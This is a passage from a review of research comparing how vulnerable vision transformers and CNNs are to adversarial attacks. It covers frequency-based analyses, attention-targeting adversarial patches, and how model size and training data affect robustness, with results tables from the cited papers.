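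Their most striking result comes from a test without any attack, in which they combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another and had each network classify the result. ViT-B chose the class of the phase image 33.92% of the time and that of the magnitude image 0.26% of the time. ResNet50 chose them 2.04% and 0.11% of the time, and almost always gave some other label. The ViT clearly recovers more from phase, but some of its advantage may come from a better ability to recognise badly degraded images, since it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the ResNet was not.

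An attacker can exploit such preferences. The attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) searches only the low frequencies of each tile, and outperformed a version that searched all frequencies.

### Different images, different frequencies

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered the whole attacked image instead of the perturbation alone. They included progressively higher frequencies and compared the models' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on unattacked images filtered the same way. The main test used CIFAR-10, PGD attacks at 8/255, four CNNs and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B).

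When images contained only low frequencies, the CNNs were nearly as accurate on attacked images as on unattacked ones. Their accuracy on attacked images peaked at around 40%, then fell to zero as higher frequencies were restored. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images at low frequencies, and this gap grew quickly. Chen and colleagues concluded that the damage comes from middle and high frequencies in CNNs, and from low and middle frequencies in transformers. Without a filter, both kinds of model had 0% accuracy on attacked images.

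They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with FGSM, AutoAttack and the Carlini and Wagner attack. But they again applied the filter only after generating the adversarial images. They suggest that filtering can "effectively alleviate" the weakness of CNNs, but these experiments don't show whether it would work against adaptive attacks, which include the filter when computing gradients.

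In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues optimised attacks within each frequency band by filtering the gradient at every step of PGD. Their main model was ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinarily trained network, while on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet the perturbations were concentrated in low and middle frequencies. They concluded that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on an ordinary ViT-B/16 for ImageNet use high frequencies less than attacks on the corresponding CIFAR-10 model do.

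These papers define "low" frequencies differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that ResNet50 is weakest at high frequencies on ImageNet-style photographs. Shao and colleagues' low-pass filter keeps waves of about 14 pixels or longer. Maiya and colleagues measured frequency inside 8-by-8-pixel blocks and called the lower half of the range low, so their low band includes many waves that the filter removes.

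### Whether frequency causes robustness

If a preference for low frequencies made models robust, giving a model that preference should make it harder to attack. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the filtered attack, tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using ResNet-18 and 50 ImageNet classes. They began with networks trained to make their features resemble brain scans of people looking at pictures, which makes the networks somewhat more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of the perturbation below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87) and even more closely with the share between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98).

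Shao, Ren and colleagues then trained networks directly to favour particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, so that only that band carried useful structure. Favouring the band from 28 to 56 cycles lowered accuracy under PGD, despite the correlation of 0.98. Favouring low frequencies raised accuracy slightly at best, although it shifted the network's preferences much further than the brain-scan training had. They concluded that the shift in frequency preference is probably a by-product of whatever makes the networks robust, though they tested no transformers.

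Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, included one. They fine-tuned three CLIP encoders on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly the output responded to low-frequency changes compared with high-frequency ones. They also adjusted each network's internal layers to strengthen or weaken its preference for low frequencies. The PGD radius was about 8/255:

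| Model | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50, stronger low-frequency preference | 2.39 | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101, stronger low-frequency preference | 0.85 | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16, weaker low-frequency preference | 2.64 | 32.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.18 | 21.7% |
| ViT-B/16, stronger low-frequency preference | 3.31 | 17.3% |

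The unmodified ViT had the strongest preference for low frequencies and the lowest accuracy under attack, and strengthening the preference made all three networks do worse, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The accuracies are too high because Chang and colleagues used default attack settings. BIM, a close relative of PGD, left all three unmodified models above 80% accuracy, which suggests neither attack was near its full strength.

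Adversarial training gives another reason to doubt this explanation. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian and colleagues added noise at different frequencies to find the band that people and networks need to recognise objects. The networks' band was two to four times as wide as the human one. The band's properties explained 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks, and the paper recommends narrowing the band. But adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, widened it further.

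Frequency is therefore more useful for describing which perturbations work best against each model than for explaining robustness. An attacker can use it to choose which perturbations to try first. An evaluation that uses only high-frequency attacks will make a transformer look more robust than it is.

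## Adversarial patches and the weakness of attention

An adversarial patch concentrates the attack in one region of the image, whereas most attacks in this debate spread small changes over all of it. If the patch covers exactly one of a vision transformer's tiles, all the changes go into a single token, which every other token can attend to from the first layer onwards. When the attacker has the model's weights, small transformers are usually less robust to such patches than comparable CNNs, and there is good evidence that attention is the cause.

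### One tile out of 196

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained two pairs of networks on ImageNet. They used the same training recipe for ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, and did likewise for ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny. The larger pair had similar clean accuracy, at 78.8% for ResNet-50 and 79.9% for DeiT-small.

They avoided ready-made CNNs because a CNN's normalisation can affect how easily a patch fools it. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, one patch fooled a ResNet-18 on 51.3% of images when the network used weight standardisation, and on 71.1% when it also used group normalisation. BiT, the ResNet family in several earlier comparisons, uses both techniques. A transformer could therefore look more robust when compared with BiT than with an ordinary ResNet.

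The attack filled a region of 16 by 16 pixels, 0.5% of the image, with random noise. It then adjusted the noise for up to 10,000 gradient steps to raise the cross-entropy loss. These are the success rates on images that both networks in a pair had classified correctly:

| Tiles attacked | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
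| 4 | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

The ranking reversed when Gu and colleagues replaced the adversarial noise with natural corruptions such as blur. Corrupting 96 of the 196 tiles fooled ResNet-50 on 18.2% of images and DeiT-small on 7.4%. Corrupting all 196 raised these rates to 49.8% and 38.9%.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, because a transformer can give a corrupted tile little weight while an attacker can design a tile that attracts weight. DeiT's attention maps fit this explanation. On both DeiT-small and ResNet-50, the largest gradient in the image usually fell outside the adversarial patch, but it fell inside more often on DeiT-small (8.3% of cases) than on ResNet-50 (0.17%).

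Several checks support the result. DeiT-small was still weaker than ResNet-50 when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label (24.9% success, against 7.4% for ResNet-50). Placing the patch at random, so that it could straddle several tiles, lowered the success rate on DeiT-small from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still above ResNet-50's rate. The weakness therefore depends only partly on the attacker knowing the tile grid.

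Comparing other architectures helps separate the effects of attention and tiling. One patch fooled MLP-Mixer, which has tiles but no attention, on 31.4% of images, about the same as ResNet-50. LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, was between the CNNs and the ViTs in robustness. Swin was about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single tile cannot dominate Swin's attention because local windows limit that attention to part of the image in each layer.

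They also tried to repair the weakness by dividing the attention scores Z by a temperature T greater than 1:

weights = softmax(Z/T)

A higher temperature makes the attention weights more even, so one token can take less of the total. This made the transformer more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy. The result is further evidence that attention matters, but the test used an attack on the ordinary loss, and one aimed at the attention scores might overcome the smoothing. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that PGD did less damage on medical scans where the network's last layer spread its attention over more tokens, although this is only a correlation.

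The attacker needs the model's weights for all of these attacks. A patch made on ResNet-50 fooled DeiT-small on 0.3% of images, and a patch made on DeiT-small fooled ResNet-50 on 0.04%. Patches also transferred poorly from one image to another.

### Why ordinary attacks neglect the attention weights

Gu and colleagues used an attack that treats a transformer like any other network. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Give Me Your Attention* that such an attack exploits only some of the ways a patch can do damage.

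Let X be the matrix of tokens that enters an attention layer, with one token per row. Let A(X) be the table of attention weights and W the learned matrix that turns tokens into values. One attention head then computes

output = A(X) · X · W

The tokens appear twice, once inside A and once on their own. By the product rule, a small change dX in the tokens changes the output by

( dA · X + A · dX ) · W

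where dA is the resulting change in the attention weights. The second term, A · dX, leaves the weights fixed and counts only the change in what the attacked token passes on. The first term, dA · X, counts the change in how much attention each token receives.

In ViTs and DeiTs, Lovisotto and colleagues compared the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights with the part that treats those weights as constants. The median ratio of the first part to the second was between 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight of the 12 layers. It was larger near the output, with medians of 0.10 to 0.47 in the last layer. PGD follows the sum of the two parts, which in most layers is almost the same as the second part alone.

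The softmax makes this part small. If a token receives a share a of some query's attention, the slope of that share with respect to the token's own score is

a(1 − a)

When 197 tokens share the attention equally, each token's attention weight a is about 0.005, and so is the slope. The slope is even smaller if the query already attends almost entirely to another token. A token with half the attention has a slope of 0.25. The gradient is therefore least informative at the start of the attack, before the patch has attracted much attention.

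An attack can have a large effect later even if the slope is small at the start. In trained transformers, the queries and keys often form two separate clusters. If the attacker moves one key towards the queries, that key's score rises with nearly all of them. The softmax then gives that token most of the attention, leaving less for the rest of the image.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on artificial data, counting an attack as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave the attacker's token at least 99% of their attention. The change needed was smaller when the vectors were longer, when their average was further from zero, and when the query and key matrices had larger weights. Training increases these weights in real networks. In the first layer, the combined query and key matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 in an untrained ViT-B, compared with 61 in a trained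 ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the attention scores between the queries and the patch's key as well as the classification loss. It measures these scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not vanish. It targets all layers and attention heads together but gives more weight to those where the patch's scores are already high. One version weights all queries equally, and another uses only the query of the extra token that feeds the classifier.

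A badly built attack on attention can be much less effective than a good general attack. Lovisotto and colleagues scale the queries and keys so that scores from different heads are comparable. When they left this step out, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy, whereas an ordinary attack with momentum had reduced it to 3.1%.

Ignoring the attention weights weakens an attack much less when the attacker can change every pixel. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) changed whole images by up to 2/255. PGD, which doesn't specifically target attention, fooled a ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of them, while an attack on its attention alone fooled it on 86.4%. The comparison is uneven because only PGD used the correct labels, but targeting attention as well could hardly have raised PGD's success rate.

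### How a better attack removed the benefit of size

Lovisotto and colleagues placed one patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. Models with "384" in their names take images 384 pixels wide, so the patch covers 0.17% of the picture instead of 0.5%. The last column shows the version of Attention-Fool that targets the extra token. These are the accuracies that remained:

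| Model | No attack | Random search | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 65.9% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 44.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
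| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |

Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 0.0% for the tiny ViT, 0.1% for the base model (ViT-B) and 1.9% for the base model with larger images (ViT-B-384). Under plain PGD, the same models scored 0.1%, 13.5% and 31.2%, so most of the apparent benefit of size came from PGD working less well on the larger models. Comparing ViT-B with ViT-B-384 also doesn't isolate model size, because the patch covers a smaller share of the larger image.

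Much of the change comes from momentum, a general improvement unrelated to attention. Momentum alone lowered ViT-B-384's accuracy under attack from 31.2% to 13.2%, and the attention loss alone lowered it to 13.0%. Using both lowered it to below 2%.

A common check for gradient masking is whether an attack without gradients does better than PGD. That check would not have revealed a problem here, because random search left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, far more than PGD did. Both attacks missed patches that the tailored attack found.

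DeiT-B-384 is the main exception. It kept 40.6%, or 39.8% under the version that counts all queries. Both figures are at most two points below the result for momentum alone, which is little more than the standard error for 1,000 images. DeiT-B also kept 13.1% where DeiT-T kept nothing, so the larger model was still more robust within the DeiT family. Since DeiT-B and ViT-B have the same architecture, the gap between them most likely comes from training.

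Two further experiments limit the result for the ViTs. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 34.7% for ViT-T and 50.1% for ViT-B. It fooled ViT-T on about 53% of the images that model had classified correctly and ViT-B on about 41%, so the larger model was still somewhat more robust. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the success rate was 100% on ViT-T, 43.6% on ViT-B and 22.4% on ViT-B-384. The attention loss did not consistently improve the attack in that test, which used only one target class.

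The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on where the patch sits. With the patch in the corner, ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy, more than any transformer. With the patch in the centre, ResNet-50 fell to 31.1%, while ViT-B stayed near zero and DeiT-B kept 11.7%. DeiT-B-384 did better than ResNet-50 in the centre, keeping 42.3% under the most effective attack, but the patch covered only a third as large a share of its image.

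Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern when they mapped the attack's success rate at every patch position. Patches near the centre worked best on ResNets, even when the photograph's main object was in a corner. On DeiTs, all positions worked about equally well. Testing with a corner patch therefore overstates a CNN's robustness more than a transformer's.

### One token in an object detector

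An object detector marks and labels everything it finds in a picture. DETR does this by passing the output of a CNN to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked it with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, designed to make it miss objects. They left out objects and detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the scores measure damage elsewhere in the picture. The scores are mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 100, on 100 photographs:

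| CNN inside DETR | No patch | Patch, ordinary loss | Patch, with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

The larger CNN did worse in one pair and better in the other under the ordinary loss, but it did worse in both under the tailored attack.

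They then restored a single token to its value in the unpatched image and left all other effects of the patch in place. For the plain ResNet-101 version, this raised the score under the tailored attack to 48.9, close to the score without a patch. Restoring the token made almost no difference when the patch came from the ordinary loss. The tailored patch therefore did nearly all its damage through one token out of several hundred, which is stronger evidence about the cause than the attention maps of DeiT.

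In a deformable transformer, by contrast, each query attends to only a few locations, often four, which the network predicts. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found that attacks like Attention-Fool had little effect on such a detector, even with larger patches.

They then designed attacks for its particular form of attention. In one, a patch steers the predicted locations towards a second patch, whose noise disrupts detection. The detector's average precision fell to 0% with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. Alam and colleagues evaluated the attack on only 40 frames, but a drop this large is convincing even in a small sample.

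Swin did well in the tests by Gu and colleagues, but they attacked it with the same general method as the other networks, not with one built around its local windows. Swin may be as robust as a CNN, but the deformable detector also looked robust until someone attacked the attention it actually uses.

### Concentrated and scattered changes

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let the attacker choose both the tile and its contents. On a DeiT, their attack picks the tile that the other tokens attend to most in the fifth layer. On a ResNet, it picks the tile with the largest average gradient. They used 2,500 ImageNet images and the official versions of both families, so the training recipes were not matched.

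Under 20-step PGD at 0.26/255 on the whole image, DeiT-S kept 53.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%. When the attack could instead change one tile without limit, ResNet-50 did better, keeping 24.0% accuracy compared with 6.3% for DeiT-S.

Fu and colleagues describe DeiTs as consistently less robust than ResNets to this attack, but the larger models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had nearly the same accuracy with one tile under attack (22.1% and 22.6%). DeiT-B was clearly less accurate only with two tiles under attack, at 1.3% compared with 7.4% for ResNet-152.

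The attack achieved most of its effect without targeting attention. The one-tile and two-tile figures come from the ordinary classification loss, and even a randomly chosen tile left DeiT-S with only 7.4% accuracy. Adding a term for attention lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%, but only when Fu and colleagues corrected for conflicts between the two gradients. When they simply added the terms, DeiT-B's accuracy was 63.5%.

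Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the small gain to Patch-Fool's attention term, which uses the weights after the softmax and so has the same small gradient as the ordinary attack. In their tests, which fixed the patch's position, Patch-Fool's loss left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, while momentum alone left it with 3.1%.

Fu and colleagues also varied how many pixels the attacker could change and by how much. These are some of the accuracies that remained:

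| Changes allowed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One tile, any amount | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| One tile, up to 128/255 per pixel value | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One tile, up to 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One tile, up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.4% of all pixels, within one tile | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| 0.4% of all pixels, anywhere in the image | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.05% of all pixels, within one tile | 69.0% | 57.0% |

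The transformer did worse than the CNN when the changes were both strong and packed into one tile, and better when they were weak, few or scattered. Scattering the same number of changed pixels over the whole image hurt both networks more than packing them together, especially the CNN.

Gu and colleagues got a different ranking for weak patches. When they limited the change in one tile to 8/255, the attack success rate was 4.1% on DeiT-small and 2.9% on ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues' figures at the same limit correspond to about 16% for DeiT-small and 33% for ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues attacked the most promising tile, which should raise both rates, especially the CNN's, because position matters more for it. But their ResNet-50 was also trained without the DeiT recipe, which Gu and colleagues used for theirs. The finding that transformers resist weak patches better may therefore depend partly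 on how the CNN was trained. The result for strong patches holds in both studies.

### Patch tests of newer transformers

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that patches can still defeat vision transformers, but most provide little evidence of how they compare with CNNs. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four ViT-B/16-size models to distinguish people from other objects. The patches had simulated creases, like those in printed clothing, and made the models miss people. The success rate was 99.97% on DINO, a model pretrained without labels, 65.2% on its much newer successor DINOv3, and 40.0% on a model pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k.

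These patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, at least 60 times the area of a single tile. A patch that large may work simply by hiding the person, and Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random noise to future work. They adapted an attack designed for CNN detectors and optimised patches for the individual transformers, so their claim that patch attacks carry over from CNNs to transformers applies to the attack method rather than to individual patches.

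*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its patches fooled ViT-B/16 on 0.71% of images and Swin-Tiny on 0.67%, against 58% for SqueezeNet, a small CNN. Adding natural noise raised the rates to 5.7% for ViT-B/16 and 10.8% for Swin-Tiny. The rates below 1% suggest that the patches were not optimised on the transformers themselves, since patches made that way fooled DeiT-small on more than half of the images. They are much closer to the rates Gu and colleagues found for patches made on another model. The results are therefore weak evidence that newer tests have overturned the earlier ranking.

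Defences can recover some accuracy. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) builds a median filter into a transformer to suppress suspicious regions while preserving detail elsewhere. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 79.8% without an attack and 46.3% under four patches, each covering 1% of the image. The patches were made with LaVAN, which Gu and colleagues had used to fool DeiT-small on every image with four smaller patches. An attack designed around the filter could lower the 46.3%, and the gain comes from the filter, not the transformer.

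### Why texture patches gave a different ranking

These results seem to conflict with the texture-patch test by Bai and colleagues, in which DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were equally robust once both were trained with the same augmentation. Training is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Gu and colleagues also trained their ResNet with the DeiT augmentation, and one adversarial tile still fooled DeiT-S twice as often as the ResNet.

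The attacks differ in what they search for. *PatchAttack* (2020) describes the texture attack as a black-box method in which a reinforcement learning agent learns to place the patches on the image. The attack does not use the model's gradients to adjust individual pixels, so it is unlikely to find the pattern that moves one key towards all the queries, especially since its patches need not line up with the tiles.

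Texture patches also cover far more of the image, up to 10% in Bai and colleagues' main test, compared with 0.5% for one tile. They probably do much of their damage by hiding parts of the object and adding misleading texture. This damage is closer to natural corruption, which DeiT-small handled better than ResNet-50. Training with CutMix prepares a CNN for such damage, but it does not reduce the influence of an attacker's token in a transformer.

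## Model size and training data from one million to 22 billion images

Attacks that targeted attention erased most of the benefit that size had seemed to give ordinary ViTs against adversarial patches. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Marco Zimmerli and colleagues at ETH Zurich, provides the broadest recent evidence in favour of size. It compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Larger models made fewer errors on altered images, and more training data helped much less. But nobody had optimised the alterations against the individual models. In white-box tests of one model family, the largest model failed almost as completely as the smallest.

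### Fitting size and data separately, then together

The smallest of the 36 models has 20 million weights. The largest, PaliGemma, which answers questions about images, has 2.9 billion. The sample also includes a ResNet, several ViTs, and encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Zimmerli and colleagues measured each model's attack success rate on ImageNet under six groups of tests and averaged the six results. They then fitted this average to the logarithm of the number of training images and, separately, to the logarithm of the number of weights:

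success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(images)

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(weights)

The success rate is therefore about 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights.

The most robust model was DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion weights and an attack success rate of 10.3%. The fit to model size predicts about 20% for a model that large, so something besides size must have helped. DINOv2 was trained on a curated set of 142 million images. Two SigLIP models, relatives of CLIP, nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many images.

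Most CLIP models did worse than expected from the amount of their training data. Random colour changes fooled one small CLIP model, trained on two billion images, on 14.4% of test images, compared with 7.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect the cause is the quality of the image-text pairs collected from the web. Their testing method may also have contributed, because CLIP had to match each image to phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, without any training on ImageNet, while most of the other models had a classifier trained on ImageNet.

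Among four CLIP models of equal size, the one trained on 400 million images had an average success rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion images selected in the same way had 24.3%. The other two, each trained on about two billion images from other collections, had 24.0% and 18.5%. The choice of images, or other differences in training, mattered more here than a sixfold increase in the number of images.

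The two separate fits also share a problem. Larger models had usually learned from more images (the correlation was 0.59), so each fit credits one factor with part of the other's effect. Later in the paper, Zimmerli and colleagues fit both together:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

The benefit of ten times as much data shrinks from 3.2 points to about half a point, while the benefit of model size barely changes. The figures imply that models in this sample trained on ten times as much data also tended to be about 1.6 times as large, and that their size accounts for most of the benefit attributed to data in the first fit. The abstract gives only the separate slopes, so anyone who reads only that will overestimate the benefit of more data.

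### How far the slopes can be trusted

Suppose a model has a success rate of 30% and its developers want 10%. With the separate slopes, the 20-point improvement requires

10^(20/13.39) ≈ 31 times as many weights, or

10^(20/3.16) ≈ 2 million times as many images.

With the joint fit, the first figure becomes about 40 and the second has more than 40 digits. The second figure mostly shows that the estimated effect of data was almost zero after accounting for size.

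Even the two-million figure depends on how one groups the models. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted models trained on web-crawled data separately from the rest, and both groups had a slope of about 4.4 points instead of 3.2. With the steeper slope, the same improvement would require about 35,000 times as many images. The largest dataset in the study is only about 18,500 times the size of the smallest, so both estimates extrapolate beyond the sample's range.

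A 31-fold increase in size lies within the sampled range, but the straight-line fit for size cannot hold far beyond that range, because it predicts a success rate of zero at about 35 billion weights and negative rates above that. The fit is already wrong at the top of the range, where it predicts about 14% for PaliGemma. PaliGemma's results in four of the six groups alone put its average at 24% or more. Many of its weights belong to its language model, which may do little for recognising objects. The counts for CLIP models also include the part that reads text, so "model size" does not mean the same thing for every model.

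The slopes also compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of enlarging one model. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 have the same tile size, image size and pretraining data, but ViT-L/32 has 3.5 times as many weights. The fit predicts that its success rate will be 7 points lower. Across the five groups other than changes of style, the rate was only 0.6 points lower on average, and it was higher under colour changes and pasted objects.

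### Masks, pasted objects and other unusual images

The six groups of tests contain these changes:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- a half-transparent mask of circles over the whole image, at four strengths;
- half-transparent grids of polygons, in seven versions;
- the main object cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background;
- 19 standard corruptions such as noise, blur and weather, at five strengths;
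- paintings, embroidery, sketches and other renditions of the object.

Some of these changes are large enough that a person would notice them immediately. But in a small check by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people still recognised 93% of images from ten easy classes under the strongest polygon mask tested.

The DINOv2 family shows how unevenly size helped. These are attack success rates for four of the groups, with ResNet-50 for comparison:

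| Model | Weights | Colour changes | Circle masks | Polygon masks | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 7.4% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 19.7% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 4.9% | 60.2% | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 3.2% | 41.9% | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 2.0% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 1.9% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The four rates fall by a total of 92 points from the smallest DINOv2 to the largest, and the two kinds of mask account for 78 of those points. Within this family, greater size therefore mostly helps models recognize masked images.

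A small network can also acquire that ability by training on similar images. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs with a polygon mask on half of the training images, then tested it on the ten easy classes with a denser and stronger mask. Its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 86.5% for DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many weights. The fine-tuned network did less well with masks in colours that it had not seen.

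All six groups test robustness to distribution shift, since none searches for a particular model's weak points. An attacker could at least choose the test a model handles worst. For DINOv2-G, that is the strongest circle mask, with a success rate of 26.6%, well over twice the model's average. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose using gradient-based attacks to test whether the trends hold.

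*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of ordinary degradation and "security" to mean resistance to an attacker. By these definitions, the 36-model study did not test security.

A model that handles ordinary image changes well can still fail completely under adversarial attack. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier built on the small model DINOv2-S on photographs of everyday objects. Its accuracy was 94.9% on clean images, 94.5% after blurring, 94.6% after JPEG compression and 94.4% in greyscale, but a 50-step PGD attack at 3/255 reduced it to 0.0%. The attack also raised the model's error in estimating depth more than tenfold and cut its score for finding other pictures of the same building from 84.5 to 0.5.

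### White-box tests across the sizes of DINOv2

In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) ran the best direct test of model size without adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of each of the four DINOv2 models and attacked the whole system with 30 steps of PGD at 8/255. They rounded the attacked images to whole grey levels and kept the typical change to about 2.6 grey levels or less.

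Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested three of the sizes at 3/255 with 50-step attacks, using the search for pictures of the same building. Besides PGD, they used SIA, which averages gradients over many transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. The search scores run from 0 to 100:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, clean | ImageNet accuracy, PGD at 8/255 | Search score, clean | Search score, PGD at 3/255 | Search score, SIA at 3/255 |
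|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 80.0% | 0.0% | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 83.4% | 0.0% | 88.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 85.5% | 0.3% | 88.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| DINOv2-G | 85.2% | 0.3% | – | – | – |

The masks and corruptions fooled DINOv2-G on 10.3% of the images it could classify, the lowest rate among 36 models, but PGD fooled it on more than 99%. DINOv2-G has about 50 times as many weights as DINOv2-S, but its accuracy under attack was only 0.3 points higher.

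There is a slight upward trend with size, which also appears in a second set of DINOv2 models with a few extra tokens meant to clean up their attention maps. These models kept 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.6% and 0.9% from smallest to largest. The larger models may have a slightly wider margin, or the attack may need more steps on them. A test at 1/255 or below could show whether the margin is real, since every model is close to zero at the radii used here. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported a benefit of size at 1/255, while *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* concluded that a larger ViT is not necessarily more robust.

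The DINOv2 family is also an imperfect test of size, because its developers trained the smaller models to imitate the largest. If imitation passes on some robustness, it would hide part of the benefit of size. This matters little when the largest model keeps only 0.3%. All four models were trained on the same collection of images, so these results don't show how the amount of training data affects robustness.

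Larger models did resist attacks better when the attacker ignored the defence. *Dithering Defense* reduces each colour channel to three levels before the model sees the image, and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under an SIA attack that ignored this step, the search score recovered to 72.0 for DINOv2-S, 82.8 for DINOv2-B and 88.9 for DINOv2-L. *Robustness Tokens* adds ten secret learned tokens to the model's input. Accuracy under attack was then 31.9% for the smallest model and 63.1% for the largest, but the attacker had computed the perturbation without those tokens. In both cases the perturbation was not designed for the complete system, and the larger models' advantage resembles their better tolerance of masks.

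Another defended system gave the opposite ranking. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses DINOv2 features to find abnormal images from a few normal examples, and shifts the input at random as part of its defence. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the smallest of three DINOv2 models performed best. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes more. The smallest model also had the best reported results without an attack, so the ranking may have as much to do with the task as with robustness.

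In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), a white-box PGD attack on DINOv2-based detectors of AI-generated images never exceeded a 62% success rate, which seems to contradict the zeros in the table. The paper credits the stability of DINOv2's features and the extra tokens that clean up attention. That explanation is hard to accept, because models with the same tokens kept less than 1% accuracy in the ImageNet test. The difference seems more likely to come from a weaker attack, or from the detectors choosing between two classes rather than 1,000.

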